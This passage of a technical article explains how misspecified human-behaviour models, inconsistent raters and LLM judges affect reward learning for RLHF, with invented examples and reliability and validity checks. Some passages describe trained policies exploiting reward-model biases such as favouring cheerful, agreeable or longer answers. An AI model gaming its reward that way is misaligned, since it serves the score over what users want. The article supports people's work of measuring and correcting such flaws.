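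The theory alone would not have guaranteed this. The researchers derive a bound on the divergence when the learner has the wrong discount rate, the factor that scales down a reward for each step of delay. With the gridworld's five actions, a maximum reward of 3 and rates of 0.98 and 0.97, the bound is 500. The squared error cannot exceed 4 in this task, so the combined guarantee would be tighter than that limit only if c were above 250. c also has to hold in every situation, including those where the value of the goal hardly affects the next move.

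The results were similar in a version of the video game Lunar Lander, where the learner had to infer the position of the landing pad on a scale from 0 to 1. Each of the ten datasets contained 10,000 observations of simulated pilots who misjudged the engine's power or had not finished learning to fly.

Ten people also played the game. They tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a policy to imitate them, then gave the learner a series of assumed models that mixed near-perfect play with a growing share of the imitation. The reward error shrank as that share grew. This is encouraging, but the error was bound to be small by the end of the series, because a 100% share is the true model. A company that refines its account of why users say thanks has no guarantee that each change brings it closer to the truth. Each experiment also had only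 one unknown number, whereas a neural predictor has a great many parameters.

*Human irrationality* (2021) reports less reassuring results from another set of simulations. Assuming noisy rationality when the person is irrational in some other way can make inference so poor that the learner would do better to ignore the behaviour and keep its initial guess. Results were significantly better when the learner assumed the right type of irrationality, even with inexact details.

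### Departures that do no harm

Skalse and Abate (2023) set a stricter standard in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, requiring the inferred reward to rank all policies, meaning all possible ways of behaving, exactly as the true reward does. A learner that assumes noisy rationality can misjudge how erratic people are and still meet this standard, but it can make no other mistake about their behaviour. The algebra in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows why misjudging this doesn't change the ranking. Behaviour depends only on the product of the reward and the person's consistency, so a learner that assumes half the true consistency infers a reward twice as large. The scale still matters for later training, since doubling every score has the same effect as doubling the optimisation strength.

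If the learner needs only the best policy, far more departures from the assumed behaviour are harmless. A learner that assumes noisy rationality can still find that policy as long as people take the best action in each situation most often and every other action occasionally. If it assumes that people always act optimally, no departure is harmless. This is a good reason to prefer noisy rationality, but the looser standard is of limited use for RLHF, where errors in the scores of second-best answers also affect the trained policy.

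Neither standard allows any error in the discount rate or in what people believe their actions will lead to. Skalse and Abate wrote in 2023 that nearly correct values would presumably give nearly correct orderings, but a year later they found that this does not hold in the worst case.

### Why a tiny error in the discount rate can matter

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, use STARC distance to tell small errors in the inferred reward from large ones. To compare two rewards, it removes everything that does not affect how they rank policies, rescales them to the same size and measures the difference. A distance of 0 means the same ranking, 1 means the opposite ranking, and unrelated rewards are about 0.5 apart. They prove that, for the standard models of behaviour, any error in the discount rate makes it impossible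 to guarantee a distance below 0.5.

Suppose the invented assistant can either answer at once or ask a clarifying question and then answer. Any reward can be turned into a second one by adding 990 points for asking the question and subtracting 1,000 from the answer that follows. With a discount rate of 0.99, the later loss counts as 990 and the changes cancel, so both rewards lead to identical behaviour. With a rate of 0.98, the later loss counts as only 980, so asking first gains 10 points. If answering at once was originally 5 points better, the second reward makes asking first the better choice. A learner that assumes 0.99 when people actually use 0.98 could return either reward, because the two are equivalent under its assumption.

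A smaller error in the rate can do the same damage if the added numbers are larger. If the true rate is 0.9899, adding 99,000 points and then subtracting 100,000 leaves a gain of 10. This is why the theorem holds for arbitrarily small errors. The need for such large numbers also suggests that the problem may be rare, since a learner biased towards small rewards would not infer them. Skalse and Abate accept that limiting the set of possible rewards might avoid the result, though the limited set must still contain the true reward.

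Mistaken beliefs about consequences have a similar effect. In an invented example, a step to the right on a slippery floor leads straight right or to either diagonal, each with probability one third. One reward gives 1 point for each outcome, and another gives −1 for straight right and 2 for each diagonal. Both average 1 point, so behaviour on the slippery floor can't distinguish them. On a firm floor, where the step always leads straight right, the first reward gives 1 point and the second gives −1.

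A further theorem covers any small change in observed behaviour. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people choose A over B 50.25% of the time if A's reward is 0.01 points higher, and 49.75% of the time if it is 0.01 points lower. A change of half a percentage point in observed choices can therefore reverse the inferred preference. Requiring rewards to have a certain overall size does not prevent this, because that size can come from parts that affect no choice, such as a constant added to every reward.

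### Why the two groups disagree

Hong and colleagues bound the error in the inferred reward on average over datasets, and they count the behaviour model's errors only for the true reward and in the situations people reach. Skalse and Abate ask for a guarantee that covers every possible reward, so one counterexample is enough to rule it out. They note that if the true reward is likely to be in some smaller set, and the learner searches only that set, a guarantee for the set holds with the probability that the true reward is in it.

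The two groups also measure error differently. If the true lead is 0.01 and the learner infers −0.01, the squared distance is only 0.0004, but the ranking is reversed. If the true lead is 1 and the learner infers 10, the squared distance is 81, but the ranking is correct. Skalse and Abate therefore reject distance between parameters as a measure. For a policy trained with a penalty, though, the reversed lead of 0.01 hardly matters and the tenfold exaggeration matters a great deal, so ranking alone is not the right measure either. Comparing parameters is also unsuitable for neural predictors, since two networks with different parameters can give the same scores. For an interpreter, it makes more sense to compare differences in score between answers to the same question.

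The most important disagreement is over whether exactly one reward fits the data best. Hong and colleagues assume that it does, which excludes the interchangeable rewards behind the discount-rate theorem. Their gridworld learner could adjust only the value of the goal, so it could not add 990 points in one place and subtract 1,000 in another. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that under a correct standard model this ambiguity is harmless as long as the reward is used in the environment where it was inferred, but the reward is not guaranteed to work elsewhere. A flexible neural interpreter falls between these cases. It can represent strange rewards, but its training may steer it away from them, and neither theory can be used to determine how far.

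### Pairwise choices with uneven attention

When raters compare two single answers, the noise level matters but the discount rate doesn't, because there are no later steps. Misjudging the noise level is harmless only if the level is the same for every pair. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, considers raters who notice some differences more easily than others. Three answers, A, B and C, have true values of 2, 1 and 0. Raters choose A over B 60% of the time, A over C 60% of the time, and B over C 88% of the time, perhaps because A's merits take effort to check while B is visibly more polished than C. The majority is right about every pair, yet a Bradley–Terry model fitted to equal numbers of each comparison scores B above A (1.11 to 0.98, with C at 0) because B beats C so often.

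This does not contradict the finding that people need only take the best action most often, because that finding assumes that some reward fits the observed behaviour exactly. Here, no set of three scores can fit all three choice rates.

A company can check its own data for this problem. Under Bradley–Terry, leads must add up. The choice rates imply that A leads B by 0.4 and B leads C by 2.0, so A should lead C by 2.4 and win 92% of the time instead of 60%. Xing applied a version of this check to 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare the answers of two AI models. Even the best-fitting scores left 4.2% of the variation in the leads unexplained, whereas sampling noise alone would leave about 2.5%. The excess is statistically significant but small, and attention may not be the cause, because pooling votes from different people and prompts can also produce it. Data can also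 pass the check and still give wrong scores, because a consistent liking for a familiar format acts like extra value and the leads still add up.

### Testing an interpreter with simulated biases

Since no general theorem settles how sensitive a particular interpreter is, its developers have to measure it. They can do so with simulated people, whose preferences they know because they chose them. For the invented assistant, the test would go as follows:

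1. The company takes a set of real questions and answers and gives each answer a score, which counts as its true value for the test.
2. It generates signals from those scores using the assumed behavioural rule, in the same quantity and mix as its real data, and trains a fresh interpreter on them. Several repetitions show how much error arises without any bias.
3. It changes one thing about the simulated users, generates new signals and trains again, leaving the interpreter's own assumption as it was.
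4. It records how far the score differences between answers to the same question have moved, how many pairs have changed order, and how much true value it would lose by choosing the answers with the highest inferred scores.
5. It repeats the last two steps with a stronger bias each time, and then with other biases.

The second step is necessary because a wrong assumption and a shortage of data cause separate errors. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) derives this result for preferences in tasks where part of the situation is hidden. The learner's mistaken beliefs about the hidden part add a term to the reward error, separate from the usual sampling error.

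*MAVRL* (2026), which presents a method for learning from several kinds of feedback, includes a severe version of the third step. Its reward model assumes nearly rational raters, with a multiplier of 5 on differences in value, while the simulated raters have a multiplier of 0.01. At 0.01, an option worth ten points more wins only 52.5% of comparisons. Developers can find a realistic multiplier by giving people tasks with known rewards. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) describes such a calibration, with four known rewards and five requests for feedback on each.

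The test also works for language models. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) trains a reward model on a mixture of pairs in which the better answer wins and pairs in which a simulated cognitive bias decides the winner. Using the same data, it also tries to correct for the bias by giving less weight to pairs whose winner looks biased.

Simulated users should share some of their biases. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that shared working conditions can push many raters in the same direction, and checks of agreement between raters will then miss the bias. The table shows how much sharing a bias matters for the assistant's cheerful line of encouragement. In this invented scenario, the line makes an answer one point worse, and users compare answers with and without it. Some users ignore quality, and either choose at random or always choose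 the cheerful answer. The figures are the leads that a Bradley–Terry model would infer for the cheerful answer from unlimited data.

| Share of users who ignore quality | They choose at random | They always choose the cheerful answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| 10% | −0.89 | −0.65 |
| 20% | −0.78 | −0.34 |
| 40% | −0.57 | +0.25 |

Users who choose at random shrink the better answers' lead towards zero but can never reverse it. A shared liking for cheerfulness does reverse the lead once about 32% of users have that preference, and training would then favour the worse answers. The company could estimate the real share of users with this preference by showing users pairs of answers that differ only in the cheerful line, along with pairs where the cheerful answer contains an obvious mistake.

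## Estimating reliability, first of the human signals and then of the interpreter

Tests with simulated users show how well an interpreter works at a chosen level of noise, but not how noisy real people's reactions are. A company has to repeat real measurements to find out. A person may react differently to the same answer on another day, and an interpreter may score the same reaction differently after retraining or under reworded instructions. The company needs to check the human signals first, because a better interpreter will not help if people's reactions to an answer are close to random.

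### Repeating, rewording and reordering

In a test-retest check, a person judges the same answer twice, separated by enough time or other work to forget the first judgment. A rewording check changes the phrasing but keeps the meaning, and an order check shows the same two answers in reverse order. When people choose between answers, each check measures the share of repeated pairs on which they make the same choice. For ratings out of 100, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest treating two ratings as the same if they fall within a tolerance such as 15 points.

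People with a real preference will sometimes fail these checks. Under the Bradley–Terry model, someone whose favourite leads by one point chooses it 73% of the time, so two independent choices agree with probability 0.73² + 0.27², or 61%. For someone who picks at random, they agree 50% of the time. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend at least 15 to 20 repeated items per rater, but with 20 the standard error of a rater's agreement rate is about 11 percentage points, as large as the gap between these two people. A small retest can estimate the consistency of a whole group, but it can't reliably identify which members are guessing when the answers are close.

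*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a retest of preferences between chatbot answers. Ten people judged the same pairs again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices, and preferred the same answer in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. This is roughly the agreement to expect from people who pick their favourite 80% of the time. They were less consistent when they had first called an answer only "slightly better", as noisy rationality predicts. The researchers left those pairs out when they tested models, which made the test more reliable but also easier.

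*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) tested raters' consistency by showing them some pairs of responses again, much later and in reverse order. Their judgments were highly stable, though they were judging how similar the responses were, not which they preferred. They agreed much less with one another. Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, was 0.606 for similarity of form and 0.329 for similarity of meaning. Low agreement between raters therefore doesn't prove that each rater is unreliable.

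Retests need not cost much. In an example from Ghafouri and colleagues, repeating 5% of 10,000 judgments adds $250 to a budget of $5,000. They advise placing at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat. For important datasets they recommend repeating 20% to 30% of the items after one or two weeks. Rewording a question takes more care than repeating it. "Is this response accurate and complete?" adds a criterion to "Is this response accurate?", so a rater could answer the two differently without contradicting themselves.

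Spontaneous signals are harder to collect twice, because a person can react to an answer for the first time only once. The company behind the invented assistant could show volunteers stored conversations on two different days and ask each time what they would have replied. That would measure how consistent people's reactions are, but the replies would no longer be spontaneous.

### How often raters contradict themselves

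Ghafouri and colleagues searched two existing datasets for contradictions. In PRISM, people rated the answers that language models gave them in conversation. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were. The researchers used software to find pairs of similar items rated by the same person, and called a pair inconsistent if the ratings differed by at least 15 points on scales that run to 100. By this rule, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%) were inconsistent.

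They then sorted 44 of the inconsistent PRISM pairs into four types of response:

- **Non-attitude (25 cases).** The person has no real preference but gives a rating anyway. One person rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100.
- **Constructed preference (14 cases).** The person forms a view on the spot, depending on what comes to mind. One person gave a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and then 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.
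- **Measurement artifact (4 cases).** The person misreads the answer or misunderstands the task. A reply that merely repeated the prompt received 47 and 1.
- **Genuine preference (1 case).** The person cares about the issue but has not settled on a view.

The researchers recommend excluding non-attitudes or giving them less weight, improving the questions that produce constructed preferences, fixing the tasks that produce artifacts, and training on genuine preferences.

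The rates are less informative than they look. In 71 of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs, the two answers differed, and a person who prefers one answer to another should rate them differently. In a robustness check in the same paper, with the same similarity threshold, 24,138 of 43,933 pairs (54.9%) were inconsistent, and the paper does not explain why this differs from 19.9%. Neither figure is a retest rate, because both include pairs of different answers.

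The 44 classified cases are true repeats, with the same prompt, answer and model. But the researchers selected them because the ratings differed, so the 57% share of non-attitudes applies only to contradictory ratings. The classification also depends partly on the topic. The researchers judged that nobody could plausibly have a preference about a greeting, and they classified all 18 contradictions about greetings and similar small talk as non-attitudes. Someone who rated the same greeting differently in two conversations might instead have been reacting to the rest of the conversation.

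The PluriHarms figure has a similar problem. The 673 observations come from only seven pairs of prompts. In four of those pairs, which account for 392 observations, the researchers themselves considered one prompt more harmful than the other. By the definitions in the paper's appendix, 106 of the 240 "inconsistencies" came from people who rated the more harmful prompt more than 15 points higher, as the researchers thought they should.

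The other three pairs are a fairer test of rewording. Across 281 observations, the two ratings differed by more than 15 points in 29.2% of cases and by more than 30 in 16.7%. One person rated two requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 and 0. For two versions of a question about finding weaknesses in software, 22.2% of people changed their rating by more than 30 points, but the changes largely cancelled out, with averages of 48.2 and 49.3. For the reactor requests, the averages were 79.6 and 64.7, and adding more raters would not remove that difference. The wording may have biased people, or they may have thought the first request really was more dangerous.

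### Does removing inconsistent raters help?

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that removing the less consistent PluriHarms raters changes the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. For this analysis they measured consistency in another way. They grouped the prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated

inconsistency = variance of a person's ratings within a theme / variance expected from a random selection of that person's ratings

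Raters who were more consistent than the median rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than the rest. The researchers repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and called the prompt harmful if most of the five rated it above 50. They compared the verdicts of groups drawn from all raters with those of groups drawn only from the more consistent ones.

This ratio does not measure repeatability, and a careful rater can score badly on it. In an invented example, one person rates five violent prompts 100, 100, 95, 100 and 100, while another rates them 90, 70, 40, 60 and 20. The second person would give the same ratings a month later, so they are perfectly reliable, but they look inconsistent on this ratio because they noticed differences between the prompts.

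People who rate near the top of a scale also have less room to vary. Ratings out of 100 can have a variance of up to 2,500 if they average 50, but only 475 if they average 95. Dividing by the variance of the person's other ratings only partly corrects for this, because a strict rater may put nearly everything in a violent theme at the top of the scale and use the rest of it for other themes. Some of the link between consistency and strictness may therefore come from this limit on variance. The flipped verdicts are also hard to interpret. The appendix reports 17 flips when only the more consistent raters vote and 11 when only the less consistent ones do, but doesn't explain how these counts produce 18.6%. Removing half the raters at random would show how many flips to expect just from having fewer raters.

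One objection is that a better statistical model of noise could absorb the inconsistencies. The researchers answer that a rating with no preference behind it needs different treatment from one that depends on wording, and that inconsistent raters lean towards leniency instead of scattering around the same average. The first answer is sound, but the second relies on the variance ratio. Another objection is that raters are not paying attention. The researchers point out that inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks, and that they vary with content and phrasing. A third objection is that existing methods work well enough. The researchers reply that averaging may not remove errors that depend on the conditions of measurement.

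They accept that nobody knows how common these problems are in other datasets, and they leave open whether filtering or reweighting raters improves a reward model. Filtering could make the model worse if it removed raters like the second one above. Filtering would also keep raters who consistently understand "helpful" in a way the developer did not intend.

### Conditions that affect many raters at once

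Averages can be far more stable than the individual judgments behind them. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark for advertising in chatbot answers, repeatedly splits its human judgments into random halves and estimates people's preferences from each half. The reliability was 0.975 when the adverts carried a label and 0.966 when they did not. If rating errors are independent and one rating has reliability r, the average of n ratings has reliability

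n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

so fifty ratings with a reliability of only 0.3 each give an average with a reliability of 0.96.

Comparing two halves of the data cannot reveal a bias that working conditions produce in both. In an example from *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, 20% of judgments come from people whose work has changed their mood or attention, perhaps through long exposure to distressing conversations. This change makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose, say, the more comforting answer. An even split between two answers then becomes 53% to 47%, however many raters take part. The comforting answer's Bradley–Terry score rises by 0.12 relative to the other answer's, and training at β = 5 would multiply its odds against the other answer by about 1.8.

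Errors that raters share also make an average less precise than the number of raters suggests. If N people work in groups of n, and errors within a group have a correlation of c, then

effective number of raters = N / (1 + (n − 1) × c)

With 1,000 raters in groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, the effective number of raters is 48. The correlation is a guess, because nobody has measured it among people who compare AI answers. The evidence that annotation work causes strain comes mainly from content moderation, so the effect remains a hypothesis. Companies could test it with their own records by checking whether choices drift during a shift or after a run of distressing prompts. They should also schedule some retests at another time of day and after different work, because under the same conditions the effect would be mistaken for part of a rater's stable preference.

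### Repeating the interpreter's side of the measurement

A trained predictor is a fixed function, so running it twice on the same input gives the same score and doesn't measure its reliability. The company has to change something that should not affect the scores, then measure how much they shift.

| What changes | How to change it | Error it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Training seed | Retrain with different random starting values | Luck in training |
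| Data sample | Retrain on a different random part of the signals | Dependence on particular people or examples |
| Base model | Start from a different language model | Preferences inherited from earlier training |
| Wording | Rephrase the instructions without changing the criteria | Sensitivity to phrasing |
| Order | Swap the positions of two answers | A preference for the first or second position |

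Some interpreters are LLM judges, language models that rate answers by following written instructions. Their ratings can change from one call to the next, so repeating the same call helps measure their reliability. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that this variation made up 44.7% of the variance in judges' scores, and stable differences between questions made up the other 55.3%. Developers can make a judge more repeatable by reducing the randomness of its output, but this doesn't change the effects of the instructions' wording or the base model.

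*Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022) describes a way to vary the seed and the data together. Each copy of the reward model starts from the same language model with a new, random final layer. For each copy, every human comparison gets a weight of 2 or 0 with equal probability, so each copy learns from a different random half of the data. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes ten reward models that share a frozen base and differ only in their final layers, which reduces storage from 90 gigabytes to about 9. But the models differ in only 20,480 adjustable numbers, so their disagreement cannot reveal errors that come from the base.

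Those errors can be large. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) compares reward models built on language models whose original training (pretraining) used different random seeds. Reward models with the same pretraining seed agreed much more often about which answer was best. When one reward model picked the best of several answers, others with the same pretraining seed also overestimated that answer. Agreement among reward models that differ only in later training can therefore reflect a shared error.

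### Values inherited from the base model

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) tested ten leading public reward models, some built on Meta's Llama models and others on Google's Gemma. The models scored single words as answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama group gave relatively higher scores to words about individual achievement and independence, such as "success" and "freedom", and the Gemma group to words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends". The pattern reversed when the question asked for the worst thing. The base models showed the same difference in the probabilities they gave these words, before they were turned into reward models.

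The ten reward models came from several developers, so differences in training could have contributed to the gap between Llama and Gemma. Christian and colleagues therefore trained their own pairs of models, one from each base, on the same human preferences with the same settings. With about 77,000 preferences, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped shrinking. They needed roughly 100,000 or more to mitigate it, and that amount did not close the gap between either model and a third base, Qwen. Two reward models from other researchers still showed a striking gap after more than 630,000 preferences, although their training method was designed to preserve some of the base model's abilities and may have preserved its values too.

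A preference among single words may have little effect on the score of a spreadsheet formula. These experiments do not measure how much it affects the scores of ordinary answers, but they do show why retraining with new seeds is not enough. If the invented company built every copy on Gemma, all of them might favour an emphasis on relationships because they share a base model, and their agreement would be counted in a reliability study as evidence about the answers. Adding a second set built on Llama would reveal the disagreement, but it would not show which set was closer to what users want.

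### An item-response test of wording

In educational testing, item response theory estimates a student's ability and the properties of each question from the same set of results. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, apply it to LLM judges. The answers take the place of students, and differently worded instructions take the place of test questions. The model, with its symbols changed here to avoid a second β, is

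P(rating is at least k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a × (quality − t_k)))

An answer has the same quality estimate under every wording, but each wording has its own a and t values. The threshold t_k is the quality at which an answer has a 50% chance of being rated k or higher, and a measures how sharply the wording separates answers near that threshold. If a is 2, an answer whose quality is half a point above t_k is rated k or higher 73% of the time.

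The researchers compared each original instruction with versions that contained typing errors, extra line breaks or a few synonyms. They calculated two figures. For prompt consistency, they took the answers that received the same rating and measured how much their estimated quality varied. They then calculated how much this spread differed between wordings, as a share of its average, and accepted up to 0.10. Marginal reliability is

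variance of estimated quality / (variance of estimated quality + average uncertainty in the estimates)

and they accepted 0.70 or more. Both limits are conventions borrowed from other fields.

They tested seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which are now well behind the leading ones. None met both limits on every criterion. GPT-4o passed for the relevance, consistency and fluency of summaries, but failed for coherence, where its prompt consistency was 0.29. All seven fell short on reliability when judging whether dialogue was understandable, with values from 0.34 to 0.53. Judges of images were reliable enough, with values from 0.80 to 0.96, but their prompt consistency ranged from 0.16 to 1.32, far outside the limit.

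More detailed instructions generally made judges less sensitive to wording. Asking the judge to reason step by step had mixed results, although Choi and colleagues report it as a further gain. For the naturalness of dialogue, it lowered GPT-4o's sensitivity from 0.10 to 0.01 but raised GPT-4o-mini's from 0.21 to 0.47, and three of the seven models got worse. Moving from a three-point to a five-point rating scale improved reliability, but a seven-point scale brought no consistent further gain.

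An individual answer's rating can change with the prompt wording even when the prompt-consistency figure is good. Two wordings can be equally imprecise, and so have the same spread, but produce errors on different answers. The company should therefore also count how many answers change rating, or how many pairs change order. The model's estimate of "quality" comes entirely from the judge's own ratings, so if the judge overrates long answers under all four wordings, length becomes part of the estimated quality.

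### Combining the sources of error

Generalizability theory accounts for several sources of error in one calculation. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, explains it with simulated data in which three LLM judges rate 120 requests written by learners of English. Each judge rates every request five times with each of four wordings of the instructions. Repeated ratings by one judge with one wording agree at about 0.93, but the reliability of a single rating falls to 0.74 when differences between judges and wordings also count as error.

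The company behind the invented assistant could run a similar study on its decoder. Volunteers reply to the same set of answers on two days. The company trains four copies of the decoder and writes two versions of its instructions, and each copy scores every reply under both versions. To estimate the variance due to retraining, the company subtracts each copy's average score, so that consistently higher scores from one copy don't count as error, and then compares two copies' scores for the same reply and instructions. The variance is half the average squared difference, so an average of 0.24 gives a variance of 0.12. The company can estimate the variance from the other sources of error in the same way. All the figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that the sources do not interact.

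| Source of variance | One score | Average over two occasions and four copies |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Human occasion | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Retraining | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Wording | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Total | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Reliability | 0.64 | 0.77 |

The reliability of one score is 0.64 / 1.00. Averaging over two occasions halves the error due to occasion, and averaging over four copies divides the retraining error by four, so reliability rises to 0.64 / 0.83, or 0.77. A second wording would raise it to 0.81. A hundred copies with one occasion and one wording would reach only 0.73, because more copies don't reduce the error from people's changing reactions.

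Kishore's simulation shows the same pattern when the sources do interact. Five repeated ratings by one judge raise reliability only from 0.74 to 0.78, while four ratings, from two judges using two wordings each, raise it to 0.88. The exact gains depend on the simulated variances, but in general it helps to sample more of whichever source causes the most error.

The reported reliability has to match how the company uses the scores. Real users normally reply once, so in daily use the four copies together would have a reliability of 0.70, not 0.77. The company must also decide what counts as repeating the same measurement. Choi and colleagues treat a thoroughly rewritten instruction as a new instrument, whereas Kishore accepts changes to the order, role description or output format as long as the criteria stay the same. If the company cares only about one particular panel of judges, their disagreements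 with other possible judges no longer count as error. In the simulation, this raises the reliability of the full panel from 0.93 to 0.98 with the same ratings.

Reliability also depends on which answers the study includes. Policy training compares answers to the same question, but a reliability study may mix easy questions, whose answers nearly all score well, with hard ones. If 0.40 of the 0.64 came from differences between questions, only 0.24 would come from differences between competing answers. The reliability of a single score for training would then be 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.36), or 0.40.

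### Errors that all the copies share

This calculation counts systematic error as reliable variation, within the variance from the answers. Suppose 0.40 of the original 0.64 reflects the target preference, and the other 0.24 comes from a tendency, unrelated to that preference, to give high marks to answers that end with the cheerful line of encouragement. If all four copies learned this tendency from the same replies, they all have it, and the reliability is still 0.64. The correlation between a single score and the target preference is the square root of 0.40, or 0.63. Unlimited averaging over occasions, copies and wordings would raise it only to 0.79.

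Kishore built such an error into the simulation by making every judge favour longer texts. The combined scores still had a reliability of 0.93 and a correlation of 0.88 with human ratings, and neither figure showed the bias. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) reports a similar problem with real essays. Each judge scored consistently but was biased in its own direction, so repeating its ratings gave a more precise estimate of the wrong score. Penalising answers on which copies disagree would not help either, because the copies all make the same error.

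Using different models helps only if they make different mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured this by comparing judges' choices between two answers with trusted labels. The main panel had ten judges, made by giving each of five public models two styles of instruction. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21. By the same formula as for groups of raters, the panel was equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Judges that differed only in training seed had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, so retraining the same model added little independent evidence.

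Stronger models from different companies were not more independent. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each chose the better answer 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which made the three equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Adding five weaker public models to a panel of six strong ones roughly doubled its effective size, from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three strong models alone. Hossain and colleagues needed trusted labels to identify the shared mistakes, because even a unanimous vote doesn't show whether the chosen answer is right.

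## Testing whether the score tracks the preference and not something else

Validity evidence is needed to show whether a score tracks the target preference or something that accompanies it, such as a friendly tone. Repeating the measurement cannot show this. The 2014 *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* sort validity evidence into five kinds, and *Evidence for Test Validation* (Sireci and Benítez, 2023) gives examples of each from educational and psychological testing.

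| Kind of evidence | What it examines in a test | A matching check on the assistant's interpreter |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Whether the items represent the construct | Experts compare a sample of the training signals with the written definition of the target preference |
| Response processes | Whether people answer for the intended reasons | Researchers ask users why they replied as they did, and find out which features of an answer move the score |
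| Internal structure | Whether the parts of the test relate to one another as theory predicts | Researchers compare the correlations between the interpreter's separate scores with those between human ratings |
| Relations with other variables | Whether scores agree with other measures of the same construct more than with measures of different ones | Researchers compare scores from replies with ratings of the same answers |
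| Consequences | What happens when people use the scores | The company trains a policy on the scores and examines its answers |

Content checks can find gaps that more data of the same kind would not fill. Sireci and Benítez describe teachers who rated, from 1 to 6, how well each item in an adult reading test measured its curriculum objective. About 73% of the items had a median rating of at least 4, and the test's developers revised or dropped the rest. The company behind the invented assistant could ask accountants to review its signals in the same way. If the target is the user's verdict after a month but every signal arrives within a minute, the accountants will find nothing in the data about invoices that go missing later.

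In another of Sireci and Benítez's examples, interviewers studied response processes by asking people who had rated the importance of "family" which relatives they had in mind. The company could ask users whether "Great, thanks!" meant that the formula worked or was a polite way to end the chat. The interpreter also has its own process for turning an answer into a score, and interviews with users cannot reveal it.

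Milli and colleagues checked the internal structure of their Twitter models. A test can fail such a check and still measure something useful. For example, Sireci and Benítez cite a test of computational thinking that its designers expected to have several dimensions. The results pointed to only one, so users could report a single score but not several.

Evidence from consequences can only be collected once the scores are in use. In schools, researchers ask whether teachers narrow their lessons to what the test covers. A policy trained on an interpreter may narrow its behavior to what the interpreter scores, and do so more thoroughly. Sireci and Benítez also repeat a warning that researchers without a plan tend to collect whatever evidence is easiest to get. For a reward model, the easiest evidence to get is its accuracy on a public benchmark.

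### Comparing two qualities and two signals

In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) describe a way to examine how a measure relates to other variables. Researchers measure at least two traits by at least two methods and tabulate all the correlations. Measures of the same trait by different methods should agree (convergent evidence), and they should agree more than measures of different traits do (discriminant evidence).

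Sireci and Benítez give data from 178 adults who took two tests, each with a reading and a mathematics section. The two reading scores correlated at 0.73 and the two mathematics scores at 0.67. Correlations between reading and mathematics scores ranged from 0.45 to 0.50, whether the scores came from the same test or different ones.

Suppose the company wants to know whether its decoder measures helpfulness or only agreeableness, meaning how closely an answer matches the user's views. Users rate 500 answers on a scale for each quality, and the decoder estimates both qualities from the users' replies. In this invented matrix, the figures in parentheses are reliabilities and the rest are correlations.

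| | Helpfulness, ratings | Agreeableness, ratings | Helpfulness, replies | Agreeableness, replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, ratings | (0.85) | | | |
| Agreeableness, ratings | 0.30 | (0.82) | | |
| Helpfulness, replies | 0.62 | 0.20 | (0.78) | |
| Agreeableness, replies | 0.22 | 0.58 | 0.35 | (0.80) |

This decoder passes because its convergent correlations (0.62 for helpfulness and 0.58 for agreeableness) are higher than the correlations between different traits, whether those were measured by different methods (0.20 and 0.22) or by the same method (0.30 and 0.35). The 0.62 is also closer to the maximum possible than it appears, because random error lowers every correlation. If the errors in two measures are independent, their correlation cannot exceed the square root of the product of their reliabilities, which here is √(0.85 × 0.78), or 0.81.

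A second invented decoder gives these results for the same answers and ratings:

| | Helpfulness, ratings | Agreeableness, ratings | Helpfulness, replies | Agreeableness, replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, ratings | (0.85) | | | |
| Agreeableness, ratings | 0.30 | (0.82) | | |
| Helpfulness, replies | 0.32 | 0.55 | (0.78) | |
| Agreeableness, replies | 0.22 | 0.58 | 0.74 | (0.80) |

The second decoder's helpfulness score correlates more strongly with rated agreeableness (0.55) than with rated helpfulness (0.32). Its two scores correlate at 0.74, close to the limit of 0.79, so they measure nearly the same thing. Its reliabilities are as good as the first decoder's. A company that checked only for convergence might also accept it, since a correlation of 0.32 across 500 answers is far above chance.

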